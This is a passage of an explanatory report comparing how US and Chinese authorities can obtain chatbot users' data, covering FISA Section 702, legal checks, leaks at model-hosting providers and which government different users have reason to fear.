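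The rules for foreign intelligence are looser. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each person. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) notes that American communications companies had to help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collected. A special court, whose orders are classified, reviewed the rules and could approve them for up to a year.

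PRISM, the programme that Snowden revealed, operated mainly under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Foreign intelligence includes information about American foreign policy interests, so agencies could target people they did not suspect of any crime. The law's definition of a service provider is broad and probably covers chatbot operators, but it is not publicly known whether any has received an order under it.

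Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders issued before then remain valid until they expire. According to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, the court had already approved the surveillance through March 2027. If Congress does nothing, agencies will then generally need an individual order for each foreigner whose data they want from an American company. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would rule out most private individuals and businesses.

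That improvement may never arrive. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to revive the programme through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to renew it before the new Congress sits. In June, two Republican senators had also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. One of the main reforms under discussion would require a warrant to search the collected messages for an American's details, which would not help foreign users such as Brazilians or Germans.

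### Courts and other checks

American companies can challenge a Section 702 order before the special court. Yahoo fought an order under an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008. If a company loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt. The right to object doesn't guarantee foreigners much protection, but it means that a judge outside the agency making the demand decides the dispute. Clarke argues that Chinese courts offer a company in Hangzhou no such judge.

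Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publish counts of the government requests they receive. American law lets them report national security orders only in broad ranges, so outsiders can tell roughly how many there are but not whom they concern. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear to publish any counts.

The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and 2020. In the 2020 case, *Schrems II*, it found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and left Europeans without an effective remedy. President Biden then limited the surveillance by executive order and created a body to review foreigners' complaints. The European Commission accepted a new arrangement in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. Philippe Latombe, the French legislator who had challenged it, appealed.

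The complaints body is open only to people from approved places, mainly in Europe, and doesn't tell them whether anyone spied on them. Another safeguard has weakened since the Commission's decision. The board that oversees privacy in American counter-terrorism programmes lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed three of its members.

| Check | American criminal warrant | Section 702 | Chinese security agencies |
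|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A judge approves each warrant | A judge approves the rules, and officials choose the targets | Officials, usually within the agency |
| Grounds | Evidence of a crime | Foreign intelligence | National security, espionage or crime |
| If the company objects | A court decides | A special court decides | It risks a fine and has no independent court to turn to |
| Published counts | From some companies | From some companies, in broad ranges | None known |
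| A foreigner's remedy | Limited | A complaints body, mainly for Europeans | A complaint to officials |

For foreigners, the American and Chinese systems are more alike in intelligence cases than in criminal ones, since neither requires a judge to approve each intelligence target. The American system still has outside judges, companies that sometimes refuse to comply, and legislators who can let a power expire. These checks are imperfect, but they make it harder for officials to use the power secretly for any purpose they like.

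The United States also has a much longer public record than China of obtaining foreigners' data from internet companies, but much of that record comes from leaks, lawsuits and declassified rulings, and outsiders have few such sources in China. Counting known cases is therefore a poor way to compare the two governments.

### Leaks at providers outside China

Dragos's experiment with planted secrets gives little reason to regard hosts outside China as safe. None of the three hosting providers that had been broken into knew until Dragos contacted them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, according to Cornelißen. The thieves made tens of thousands of requests with the stolen AWS keys, listing stored files, searching for more passwords and creating accounts for themselves. On the marketplace for cheap model access, people on home internet connections opened the planted links and tried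 the passwords by hand. A large American provider opened one link more than two months after the only request containing it.

Together AI, an American host, has disclosed a leak of its own. An AI coding agent accidentally published an access token while working on a public code repository. Someone used the token to download stored samples of prompts that customers had sent to MiniMax, GLM and Kimi models in June and July 2026, and searched them for passwords. Customers who chose Together to keep their text from the Chinese developers may have achieved that and still had the text stolen.

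Phala, another host, reported that an intruder had taken over a server running without its full protections. The intruder could read requests to a DeepSeek model for about two and a half weeks. It is unclear whether Together and Phala are among the three providers that Dragos found. OpenRouter says that some affected providers have not published anything.

The finding about links in customers' prompts concerned one Chinese developer, which Dragos did not name and OpenRouter later identified as MiniMax. It is not evidence about Chinese developers as a group, and the published results don't compare providers by country. Dragos recommends buying directly from a model's developer, since every intermediary can read the prompt. A Kimi customer who did so would deal with fewer companies, but would have to send prompts to Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer.

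### Which government does the user have reason to fear?

An American official loses little if the American government reads a draft negotiating position, because the government already owns the official's work. China could use the same draft in the negotiations, and could use the official's private troubles to try to recruit the official. For this user, treating DeepSeek differently from ChatGPT is not a double standard. Hackers could still steal the text from an unapproved American service, however.

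A Chinese dissident in Berlin has even more reason to avoid a service in Hangzhou. Chinese state security may want the names of the dissident's contacts and can put pressure on relatives at home, so even a small chance of access is too high. American agencies have less interest in those names and cannot pressure the family in the same way. American access could still matter if the dissident wanted to visit the United States, because Section 702 allowed officials to search the collected messages when vetting foreign travellers, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

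A Brazilian firm can't count on either the Chinese or the American government to leave its data alone. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the American National Security Agency had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. The American government denied that it stole trade secrets to benefit American companies. Which government a private firm should worry about more depends on its business. If it sells soya to a Chinese state trading company, the lowest price it would accept is most useful to the Chinese government. If it deals with a country under American sanctions, it may worry more about the American government. The firm could keep its prompts from AI companies in both countries by running an open-weight model on its own server.

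A student in Toronto who asks about calculus and a recent breakup is of little interest to either country's spies. The student is more likely to suffer from an ordinary leak, or to be embarrassed that a contractor read the conversation. Spies could become more interested if the student has family in China or later takes a sensitive job.

Some people have more to fear from their own government than from China's. Texas police can arrest a student in Texas, which Chinese agencies can't do, and they can ask a court to order an American company to hand over the student's chats. They would find it much harder to get chats from DeepSeek, because Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police without official permission. Someone who mainly fears the American authorities could therefore reasonably make the opposite choice from the Department of Homeland Security.

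### China's warnings about American models

China's Ministry of State Security has similar worries about American AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially support users in mainland China, so developers there often reach GPT and Claude through relay services. The ministry warned about these services on 8 June 2026. According to Jiang, it was concerned that some stored users' data without adequate encryption and that data could leave China without authorisation. It advised developers to use authorised platforms.

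The warning about careless relays applies in any country, and Dragos found much the same problem among resellers five months later. The warning about data leaving China mirrors Western concern about DeepSeek, because a Chinese engineer who sends source code to Claude gives it to a company that American courts and intelligence agencies can reach.

The minister, Chen Yixin, went further in an article that September. He listed espionage and data leaks among the dangers of AI, and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing hacking threat. Like most Western warnings about DeepSeek, his argument was about what a rival could do. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

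The American and Chinese governments each have good reason to keep what their officials write away from the other country's companies. China's objection to the American order on DeepSeek is harder to take seriously because the order leaves private users free to choose DeepSeek, while China requires AI services for the public to pass a government security review and register before launch.

### General risks and Chinese ones

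Training on users' data by default, long retention, human reviewers, intruders and careless middlemen are risks of chatbot services in general. Banning only Chinese services does nothing about them, and may give staff false confidence in whatever replaces DeepSeek. Rules for all outside chatbots, like those of India's finance ministry and Taiwan's armed forces, address these risks better.

The Chinese and American governments can both obtain a foreigner's chats, but American companies have more ways to resist, and outsiders have more ways to learn of abuses in the United States. The difference is large in criminal cases and smaller in intelligence cases. It would grow if surveillance under Section 702 ended in March 2027, and shrink if a new executive order replaced that surveillance with a programme that had fewer safeguards.

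The risk specific to hosted Chinese services is that Chinese security agencies could obtain users' data by pressuring the companies' owners and staff in China. This risk is serious for people whose work or politics interest the Chinese government, and slight for most others.
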